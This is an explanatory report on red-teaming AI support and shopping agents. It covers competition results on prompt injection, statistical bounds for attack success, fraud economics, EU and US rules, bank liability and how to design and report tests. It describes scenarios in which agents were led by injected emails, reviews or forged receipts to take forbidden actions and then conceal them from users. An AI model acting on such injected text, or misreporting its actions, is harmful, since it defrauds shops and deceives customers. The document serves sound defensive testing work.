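Suppose an attacker reaches 40% of his goals within 100 tries and α is 0.4. The formula predicts 76% within 1,000 tries, whereas treating every goal as equally hard would give over 99%. In the researchers' tests, data from 100 tries predicted the results at 1,000 with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini trailed another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The formula assumes that an attacker's chance on a given request stays the same from try to try, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from earlier tries.

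### 1.8 million attempts on 22 models

The security company Gray Swan has run two large competitions that show how much results depend on what is counted and which attacks are used. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents that ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, a medical clerk agent had instructions to look up only the current user, and the attacker had to obtain another patient's records. In another, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun.

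Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 62,000 of those attempts broke the agents' policies, a rate of 3.4%. The reported average is 12.7% because it was calculated per user session. Every model broke its policy at least once in every scenario, so the rate per scenario is 100%.

Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. For an agent that reads uploaded receipts, the receipts may therefore be more dangerous than the customer's messages.

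Zou and colleagues then built a test set from the winning attacks. They filtered out doubtful successes with a stricter AI judge, kept up to five attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, and ran the resulting 4,700 attacks on 19 models. The models broke policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios with a single query per scenario. Most models broke it in nearly all scenarios within 10 to 100 queries.

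These figures apply to an attacker who already has attacks that worked on some agent. In the competition, about one attempt in 29 succeeded, and the test set excluded the failures. The set also included attacks that had already beaten some of the same models, so part of the result was repetition. Repetition can't explain all of it, because the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't in the competition. Variety probably helped too, since there were over 100 attacks per scenario and each query could try a different idea. That makes the tries closer to independent than resending one message would.

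A lone fraudster experimenting on the shop might achieve something closer to 3.4%, while the test-set figures better reflect what happens once successful methods circulate on a forum. Neither is a forecast for the support agent, which has its own policy and tools.

The researchers also compared each model's resistance with its capability, measured by its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack, but there were many exceptions. The models o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in resistance. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, without a matching gain in resistance. Letting models reason for longer made no consistent difference.

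### Indirect injection in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) gives the results of the later competition, the Gray Swan contest that CAISI also reported on. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The results exclude four of these scenarios, which served as a pilot.

Each scenario began with an agent partway through a legitimate task. The attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a product review, and had to use it to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, the attacker also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the action. In one scenario, a user asked a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attacker had to make it post a one-star review and tell the user that it had posted five stars. In most scenarios,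 a program checked the action and an AI judge scored the reply.

Attackers could read the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call they needed, advantages that few real attackers would have. The researchers therefore call their rates an upper bound on what a single injected text can achieve, which is too strong because more skilled attackers could do better with the same information.

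Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Companies have since released newer models, so the differences between these rates are more informative than the rates themselves.

The same results look much worse when counted by scenario. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The Opus result also shows that real attempts are far from independent. The model faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken the model in about 30 scenarios. The actual number was lower because successes clustered in the easier scenarios and participants did not spread their efforts evenly.

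Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. As in the 2025 test set, these percentages come only from attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model.

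Attacks that had succeeded against a model often failed when rerun on the same model. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the reruns worked. Some attacks succeed on the first trial partly by luck, so successful attacks need to be retried. Failed attacks do too, since an attack that works half the time has an even chance of failing a single trial.

The researchers found a correlation of −0.31 between capability, measured by GPQA score, and attack success, which is weak and not statistically significant. With only 13 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Within the Claude family, more capable models were more resistant. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores and very different attack success rates, so the researchers think that how a developer trains its models matters more than capability.

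### What zero out of 400 shows

None of the tester's 400 split requests led to a wrongful approval, going by the written policy. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, which gets smaller as p rises. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

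If none of 400 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.75%. If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of tests this size would produce at least one success.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so when n is large the bound is approximately 3/n. For n = 400, that is 0.75%.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
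|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To claim a rate under 0.1% with 95% confidence, the shop needs 2,995 independent attempts with no successes, or 3,000 by the rule of three. One success in 3,000 raises the upper bound to about 0.16%. To allow for one success and still make the claim, a tester should plan for about 4,750 attempts from the start.

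### When 400 attempts are worth 20

The 0.75% bound is valid only if the 400 attempts are independent. Suppose 20 testers made 20 attempts each, and each tester mostly repeated one idea. The shop has then seen only about 20 ideas fail. If we count testers instead of attempts, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), so as many as about 14% of similar testers might break the agent if they each had 20 attempts.

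If the attempts really are independent, the two bounds agree, because a 0.75% chance repeated 20 times comes to about 14%. They differ when one tester's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, all 20 of a tester's attempts have the same result, and the bound is 14% per attempt as well. Survey statisticians deal with cases in between by calculating an effective sample size:

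n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per tester and ρ measures how similar one tester's results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.1, the 400 attempts are worth about 138 and the bound is 2.2%. A test with no successes can't provide ρ, since all its results are the same. The tester has to estimate it from attacks that sometimes work, or else report the 14% per tester alongside the 0.75%.

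Uchibeke's study of an enforcement check has the same problem on a larger scale. The check let through no unpermitted transfers in 69,297 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.0043% per run. But the runs replayed attacks from only 790 contest sessions, so Uchibeke quotes a bound of 3/790, or 0.38% per session, which is almost 90 times higher. Even this bound assumes that the sessions are unrelated, which would be wrong if some people opened several.

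Grouping also affects results above zero. Without the check, the models in that study requested a payment in 37.1% of 76,842 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 36.8% to 37.5%. Uchibeke resampled whole sessions instead and got an interval of 25.7% to 48.8%.

Most of the attempts in a competition can also come from a few people. In the 2026 contest, the top 50 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The most widely effective family of attacks, which posed as the control panel of a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and one person submitted all 63 versions. After 20 attempts from each tester, a shop will usually learn more from a new tester than from 20 more attempts by an existing one. But getting the upper bound on the success rate per tester below 1% would take 299 testers without a success, and few shops could afford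 to hire that many.

### From rates to money

For a given attack class, the shop's expected loss is

attempts × success rate × loss per success.

At a 12% success rate and $500 per success, each forged-document attempt costs the shop $60 on average. For the split requests, the tester has only an upper bound on the success rate. If fraudsters made 1,000 attempts at $900 each, the expected loss would be at most $6,750 under the 0.75% bound and $126,000 under the 14% bound. The shop shouldn't budget on the lower figure unless it has reason to think that the 400 attempts were independent.

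A rate limit restricts how many attempts someone can make in a given time. Suppose a fraudster with a supply of accounts uploads 200 forged documents a day, and the shop's weekly fraud review catches him after seven days. The expected loss is $84,000. If the shop can link his accounts and hold him to ten attempts a day, the expected loss falls to $4,200. His expected profit per attempt stays the same, but he makes only 70 attempts before the review catches him, instead of 1,400.

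A lockout closes an account after a set number of failed attempts and can remove the profit altogether, because the fraudster has to pay for new accounts. Suppose a fraudulent refund is worth $300 to him once he has resold the goods, each attempt costs him $2, and each new account costs $20. He uses an account until his first success or until the shop locks it. If the attempts are independent, his average profit per account is

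S × (300 − 2/p) − 20,

where S is his chance of success before the lockout, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Attempts before lockout | Profit per account at 12% a try | Profit per account at 1% a try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $14 | −$19 |
| 5 | $114 | −$15 |
| 20 | $241 | −$2 |
| 100 | $263 | $43 |

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a lockout after 20 attempts is just enough to make the fraud unprofitable. At 12%, the fraudster profits even with only one attempt per account, so the shop would have to raise the cost of an account above $34 or make the agent better at refusing forged documents.

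Lockouts also affect honest customers, whose repeated attempts aren't independent either. The agent refuses 3% of legitimate requests, but it will probably refuse a customer every time if she has only a blurred photograph of her receipt. A lockout after five refusals would then close her account, whereas almost nobody would get five refusals in a row if they were random.

A per-account lockout on credential resets does little against an attacker who doesn't care which account he gets. He can try once on each of 100,000 accounts and, at a success rate of 0.1%, expect to get into 100 of them without triggering a single lockout. Stopping him requires a control that covers all accounts together, such as an alarm when the number of resets per hour rises sharply.

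An average success rate can also badly understate the loss. Suppose persuasion works 1% of the time because one wording in 100 always wins a $500 refund and the others never do. A fraudster who picked a wording at random for each of 200 attempts would expect two refunds, worth $1,000. If he kept using the winning wording once he found it, he could expect about 114 refunds, worth $57,000. Reporting the success rate of the best single attack separately from the class average would reveal this difference.

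### Attacks that nobody tried

These bounds apply only to further attacks like the ones in the test, made by similar people on the same agent. In Uchibeke's study, forged receipts from eight contest sessions produced 111 of the 113 unpermitted transfers at level 2 when the models saw full conversations. If the people who forged them had not taken part, the total would have been two, and the remaining data would have given no sign that any were missing.

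The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attack uses a new method is roughly the number of methods seen exactly once, divided by the number of attacks so far. If 30 methods each appear once among the tester's 1,000 attacks, about 3% of further attacks from the same source should use a method she hasn't seen. The estimate doesn't show whether the new methods would work, and it doesn't cover a fraudster who thinks differently from the testers.

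It can also be falsely reassuring. If a program generated all 400 split requests from a few templates, no method would appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new one would be zero. Another 3,000 requests from that program could bring the bound for its own attacks below 0.1%, but would provide no evidence about methods its templates can't produce.

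## Standards, test laboratories and retesting

No law or standard yet specifies how to red-team an agent that approves refunds or resets passwords, or how low its error rates must be. A shop that uses such an agent has to build its own test from general security law, voluntary guidance and the methods that banks and laboratories use on other systems.

### Binding rules

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to keep it throughout their life. They must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their output by exploiting weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no maximum error rate or test procedure.

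It also leaves out the support agent. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but not refunds or password resets. Even for the listed uses, the duties haven't started. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

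A separate part of the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing. This testing covers the model, but not the policy, tools and checks that a shop adds to it.

Banks, insurers and payment companies in the EU have stricter duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Most of them must test the systems behind their important functions every year. Supervisors also select some firms for a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years, in which testers imitate the criminals most likely to attack that firm. DORA has no separate rules for AI agents, but a bank's reset agent could be covered as part of an important function. The shop is not a financial firm, so DORA doesn't apply to it.

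The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to the support agent if the shop has customers in the EU. Article 32 requires companies that handle personal data to have security suited to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regular testing. The company chooses the method and the frequency.

### American guidance

The US standards agency NIST has published a good deal about AI agents in 2026, all of it voluntary. Early in the year it asked for public comments on securing them, and in February it launched a programme of standards work with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to take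 part early because the resulting standards may influence procurement requirements and what supervisors ask for, which could make voluntary guidance hard to avoid.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the most useful document for a shop. It sets out ten design principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, with minimal and temporary access that someone can revoke. The system should keep what the agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try, involve people when the stakes are higher, and record actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its detailed practice guide.

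A tester can turn several of these principles for building an agent into attacks. For example, she can revoke the support agent's access to the reset tool and check whether the agent can still use it in a conversation already under way, or she can try to get the agent to delete an entry from its own log.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) gives ten practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, but it is less relevant here than that suggests. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI, since an executive order of September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the term.) Its main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and it covers only "uninstructed" actions, which neither the operator nor an adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*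 points out that this excludes prompt injection. A serious unauthorised payment by the support agent could therefore count as an incident under the document if the agent made it of its own accord, but not if it was responding to hidden text in a receipt.

NIST may later issue guidance on deliberate attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. In November, NIST also issued a draft for 2026 with the same title as the attack catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft is intended to provide terms for later standards.

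Payment specialists haven't agreed on a test either. GFTN, which organises financial technology events, listed a roundtable in November 2026 whose agenda included what to test before trusting an agent to transact.

### Who bears the loss

Without a standard, a company's main reason to test an agent is to avoid losing money. A shop that runs its own support agent bears the cost of wrongful refunds. Responsibility for losses is much less clear when an agent spends from a customer's bank account, and during 2026 several US banks tried to settle it through their terms of service.

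According to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, Citi holds customers responsible for the outside agents they let into their accounts, even if someone hacks the agent, and PNC and Citizens have made similar changes. Customers who use Citi's own AI tools take on no extra liability, so the bank has a financial reason to test those tools but less reason to care how well other companies test theirs.

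Such terms may not settle the matter in court. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transactions, and a contract cannot waive the rights the Act grants. But CBA, a trade group for US banks, argues that the limit may not apply to transactions made by agents. A consumer who gives a card or login details to another person may be liable for that person's transactions, including unintended ones, and the group thinks the same could hold for software. Banks would benefit from this reading. It is harder to apply when a fraudster has hijacked the agent, because the customer never gave the fraudster a card or login details.

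Under British law, it is similarly unclear what the customer agreed to. A payer can consent to payments in advance. Abbasova's article for RUSI distinguishes permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from a wider freedom to choose who gets paid, but the rules don't specify which of these a customer grants when setting up an agent. A company could reduce the doubt by writing the narrower permission into its policy and adding a check that enforces it.

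*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it has protocols for deciding who is liable. The bank also wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account.

Bank of America and five other banks published joint principles for safe purchases through AI agents in September 2026. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their complaint about "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". InfoCom's Greek article *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) reports that the banks propose basing liability on where risks and errors enter. That seems fairer than holding the customer liable for everything, but it requires evidence of where the error entered. If an agent pays a fraudster because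 of hidden text in an invoice, the cause could be a weak model, a missing check or an owner who set no limits.

The six banks therefore want a record that runs from the customer's instruction to the payment (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026). A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). The principles are not binding, but a paper on how to implement them comes next (The Paypers, *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles*). In The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, 58% of merchants report that agents already buy from them, but only 41% have high confidence in the arrangements for deciding who pays.

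### A threat-led test of a bank

The European Central Bank's framework for threat-led tests, TIBER-EU, dates from 2018, and the bank revised it in 2025 to match DORA. A test has four main steps:

1. Scoping. A small control team inside the bank chooses which important functions to test and sets targets, such as gaining the ability to release a large payment. The supervisor approves the scope. The staff who defend the bank's systems are not told that a test is coming.
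2. Threat intelligence. An outside company studies who would plausibly attack this bank and how. It looks for leaked passwords, exposed systems and criminal groups that have hit similar banks, then writes attack scenarios.
3. Attack. The testers follow the scenarios against the live systems for at least 12 weeks. The control team can halt them at any time. If they get stuck, it can give them a "leg-up", such as an ordinary employee's login, so that they can still test the later stages.
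4. Closing exercise. The testers and defenders go through the attack together and compare what the testers did with what the defenders noticed. They also try variations, a practice called purple teaming because it mixes the red team with the defending "blue" team.

The bank then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules. The attestation does not confirm that the bank is secure.

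Testing without telling the defenders is good at revealing failures that cross departments. In the Instagram takeovers, attackers used the recovery tool for 44 days before Meta discovered them. An ordinary attack test could have found the bug, but only a test the defenders didn't know about could have shown how long they would take to notice an attack.

Red-teaming is a poor way to measure an error rate, because one team follows a few scenarios and may need only one weakness to reach its target. Another team might have taken a different route or failed.

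### A certification test in a laboratory

A certification laboratory tries to remove the variation that a threat-led test encourages. Accreditation bodies assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing competence that covers trained staff, valid methods and complete records, among other things. The laboratory follows a fixed procedure. In FIDO's fingerprint tests, for example, it presents each fake ten times and compares the results with a pass mark. Another laboratory should reach about the same result, so a buyer can compare products tested at different laboratories.

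A pass shows that one version of a product stayed within a set limit when tested with the attacks in the procedure. It is little evidence about other routes into the company that installs the product. For example, a laboratory could certify the program that inspects documents uploaded to the support agent, and the agent could still send a reset link to a stranger who uploaded nothing.

| What the shop wants to know | Suitable test |
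|---|---|
| Could a capable gang take money or accounts, and would staff notice? | Threat-led test |
| Does a document checker meet the limit its supplier advertises? | Laboratory test |
| Which of two models copes better with known attacks? | The same fixed attacks on both |
| How often does the current agent approve forged documents? | Attack test with counted attempts |

Certification of a management system does not show whether an agent can withstand attack. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and a company can meet them while its agent remains easy to fool.

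### Setting up a test of the support agent

The shop's test can borrow the live setting from the bank and the counted attempts from the laboratory.

A test starts with written permission, because breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries. The shop can permit attacks only on its own systems, so the tester also needs agreement from the companies that supply its model, payments and email, or test versions of their services. The permission should state the dates, the systems in scope and who can stop the test at any hour.

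The shop then creates customer accounts with real test orders, payment cards that it controls and mailboxes that the testers can read. Refunds go back to the shop's own cards, and a successful reset locks out only a colleague. The accounts need ordinary names and purchase histories, because an address such as "redteam07" could signal a test, and the model might then act more cautiously than usual. The finance department keeps a list of the accounts to correct the books. If the shop also wants to test detection, its fraud team shouldn't have that list.

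Before any attack, the tester writes down the facts of each case, for example that the grinder works or that the person asking for a reset doesn't own the account. She also specifies the attacker, who in the main test has read the policy, can send up to ten messages in a conversation and revises his story after each refusal. His forgeries take no more effort than the Enhanced-Basic band in Common Criteria allows. She reports separate results for a few extra testers who see only the chat window.

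The 1,000 attacks come from 20 testers, who each hold 50 conversations: 15 using persuasion, ten with hidden instructions, five with forged documents and 20 with split requests. Every tester attempts every class because, if different people handled each one, a difference in results between classes might only reflect the testers' skill. Afterwards, the testers get two days to try whatever they like.

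The 2,000 legitimate requests are a random sample from the shop's logs, with personal details replaced. Two staff members label each one before it goes to the agent. The tester adds a separate set of honest but awkward cases, such as owners who have lost access to their mailbox or cancelled their card, because a random sample may contain too few of them. She excludes this set from the false refusal rate, which describes ordinary customers.

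A program scores refunds by checking the payment log and resets by checking the outgoing mail. People read the conversations only to look for leaks of personal information and to resolve disputes about the policy.

### What testing software covers

Software can send many of the text attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) assesses a free Microsoft toolkit. PyRIT revises its prompts when a model refuses, logs every exchange and can rerun tests automatically after a model update. The evaluation is part of a joint project with the OWASP AI Exchange that also produced a guide to red-teaming agents with 12 categories of threat.

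PyRIT tests the model and, according to the Alliance, "does not natively model agent state, authorization, or tool execution". One suggested test escalates an agent's permissions in PyRIT's own environment and then attempts forbidden actions. Since those permissions are simulated, the result shows how the model responds but not whether the shop's software would allow the action. To find that out, the shop would have to connect the toolkit to its real chat window and score the results from its own logs.

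PyRIT also has no official library of attacks, so its coverage depends on what the user writes. An organisation that reports only "tested with PyRIT" has not disclosed which attacks it used.

### When to stop

The tester fixes the number of attempts for each class of attack before starting and reports all of them. Otherwise, the shop could keep testing until it got a result it liked. If an attack class works 1% of the time, there is about a 37% chance that 100 independent attempts all fail. A shop that ran this test three times and reported only the best result could advertise zero successes about 75% of the time.

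Repairing an agent during a test can make the measured attack success rate misleading. Suppose a tester finds a working attack on a shop's agent on the third day, and the shop changes the prompt that evening. The attempts made before and after the change are on two different versions, so their combined success rate applies to neither. But the shop can't leave a serious vulnerability open until the test ends. The practical answer is to repair the live agent at once, finish the original test on a frozen copy of the old version, and test the new version separately.

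All testing should stop immediately after certain events, such as an attack reaching a real customer's account or a refund going to a card outside the test. A tester who runs out of ideas early should report it, but should not stop and claim success.

### Who should run it

The shop's own staff know the policy and can test every week at little cost. But they may share the assumptions of the colleagues who built the agent, and they have an interest in a good result. Outsiders bring different ideas, and customers have more reason to believe them. However, outsiders cost more and need time to learn the system, and the shop can choose lenient testers. Hiring an outside company doesn't make a test independent if the shop picks the attacks or can suppress the report.

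Under DORA, a bank may use its own staff for a threat-led test if the supervisor approves, but it must bring in outside testers for every third test, and the threat intelligence must come from outside. The largest banks must use outside testers every time. The three US agencies also recommend independent external auditors, according to National Law Review.

It makes sense for the shop to run routine tests in-house and hire outside testers before the agent first gets its reset tool, then again after any major change. The outside testers should choose their own attacks, and their fee shouldn't depend on the result. Companies that test their own products can publish their data and scoring code, as Uchibeke largely did, so readers can check the results.

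### Publishing attacks or withholding them

Whoever finds a working attack should tell the shop the same day. If the weakness is in the model or in a supplier's software, they should also tell the supplier, since other companies probably have the same problem.

Deciding whether to publish the attack is harder. Publishing lets other companies check their own agents, lets researchers verify the claim and puts pressure on a supplier that is slow to act. But anyone can copy a published wording in seconds. The supplier may also have no complete fix, because even after a model is trained to refuse one wording, similar ones may still work.

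Publishing an attack can also make it less useful as a test. If its text ends up in a later model's training data, that model may refuse the exact wording without being any better at resisting fraud. Some testers withhold material for this reason. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* mentions that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, which outsiders can't see.

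Keeping tests secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks were any good. The shop could publish the attack classes, the counts and a few examples that have since been fixed, and give an independent reviewer access to the rest. It should agree beforehand with suppliers how long they have to fix a flaw before it is disclosed. Security researchers often allow 90 days for ordinary software, but a trick already circulating on a forum justifies a much faster warning, because secrecy would then protect only the fraudsters.

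### When to test again

A certificate records how one version of an agent performed on the date it was tested. If a shop edits its agent's prompt every week and its supplier updates the model every two months, a certificate valid for a year would cover about 52 prompts and six models, although the laboratory would have tested only one of each. A certificate should therefore expire at the next significant change to the agent. It should also have a fixed end date, because attackers' tools improve even when the agent stays the same.

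Repeating the full test after every edit would be too expensive. The shop can match the retest to the change:

| Trigger | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Everything, with newly adapted attacks |
| New prompt wording | Recorded attacks and legitimate requests, plus new attacks on the changed passage |
| New tool or wider permission | Every class that could misuse it, especially in sequence with existing tools |
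| New policy | New labels for all cases, then attacks on each changed rule |
| New code in an enforcement check | Forbidden tool calls from every entry point |
| Published attack | That attack and variations of it, the same day |
| No known change | A small recorded set every week, in case the supplier changed something without notice |

New tools need particular care because they can make existing permissions dangerous. For example, if an agent that can already authorise resets gains the ability to update phone numbers, an attacker can add his own number and use it to get a reset. Testing the new tool alone would miss this.

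Small recorded sets can also mislead. Suppose the number of successful forgeries rises from 12 to 20 out of 100 after an update. Between two separate samples, a difference at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. The shop can learn more by running each document ten times on both versions and looking for documents whose success rate has changed. Changes are easier to detect in the legitimate requests because there are more of them. A rise from 60 to 90 refusals in 2,000 would be unlikely to be chance.

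### What the report should contain

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the results still apply to the agent now in use. For the support agent, the entries might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version, settings and the supplier's filters |
| Dates | 2–13 November 2026 |
| Prompt | Version 14, with the full text in an appendix |
| Tools | Order lookup; refunds up to $500; credential resets |
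| Policy | Version 6, which has no rule about total refunds |
| Enforcement check | Software version, and the entry points the testers used |
| Attackers | 20 testers who had read the policy; up to ten messages per conversation |
| Successful attack | A forbidden refund paid, or a reset link sent to someone who had not shown ownership |
| False refusals | 60 of 2,000 (3%), or 35 of 1,975 (1.8%) if the agent was right in every disputed case |
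| Best single attack | Its class, and how often it worked when repeated |
| Expiry | The next change in the model, tools or policy, or 13 May 2027 |

The attack results need their own table, with the number of testers as well as the number of attempts:

| Attack class | Conversations | Wrongly approved | 95% range for the rate | Testers who succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 300 | 3 (1%) | 0.2% to 2.9% | 2 of 20 |
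| Forged documents | 100 | 12 (12%) | 6% to 20% | 7 of 20 |
| Hidden instructions | 200 | 4 (2%) | 0.5% to 5.0% | 3 of 20 |
| Split requests | 400 | 0 (0%) | Up to 0.75% | 0 of 20 |

The ranges assume independent attempts, so for split requests the report should add the upper bound of 14% per tester.

The last field lists the attacks that were not tried. In this example, they include planting false notes in the agent's memory, making it refuse honest customers, and attacking it in any language but English. The tester should give a reason for each omission, such as lack of time or a supplier's refusal to allow the attack. A shop about to open a Spanish-language service would know from this list that it needs another test first.
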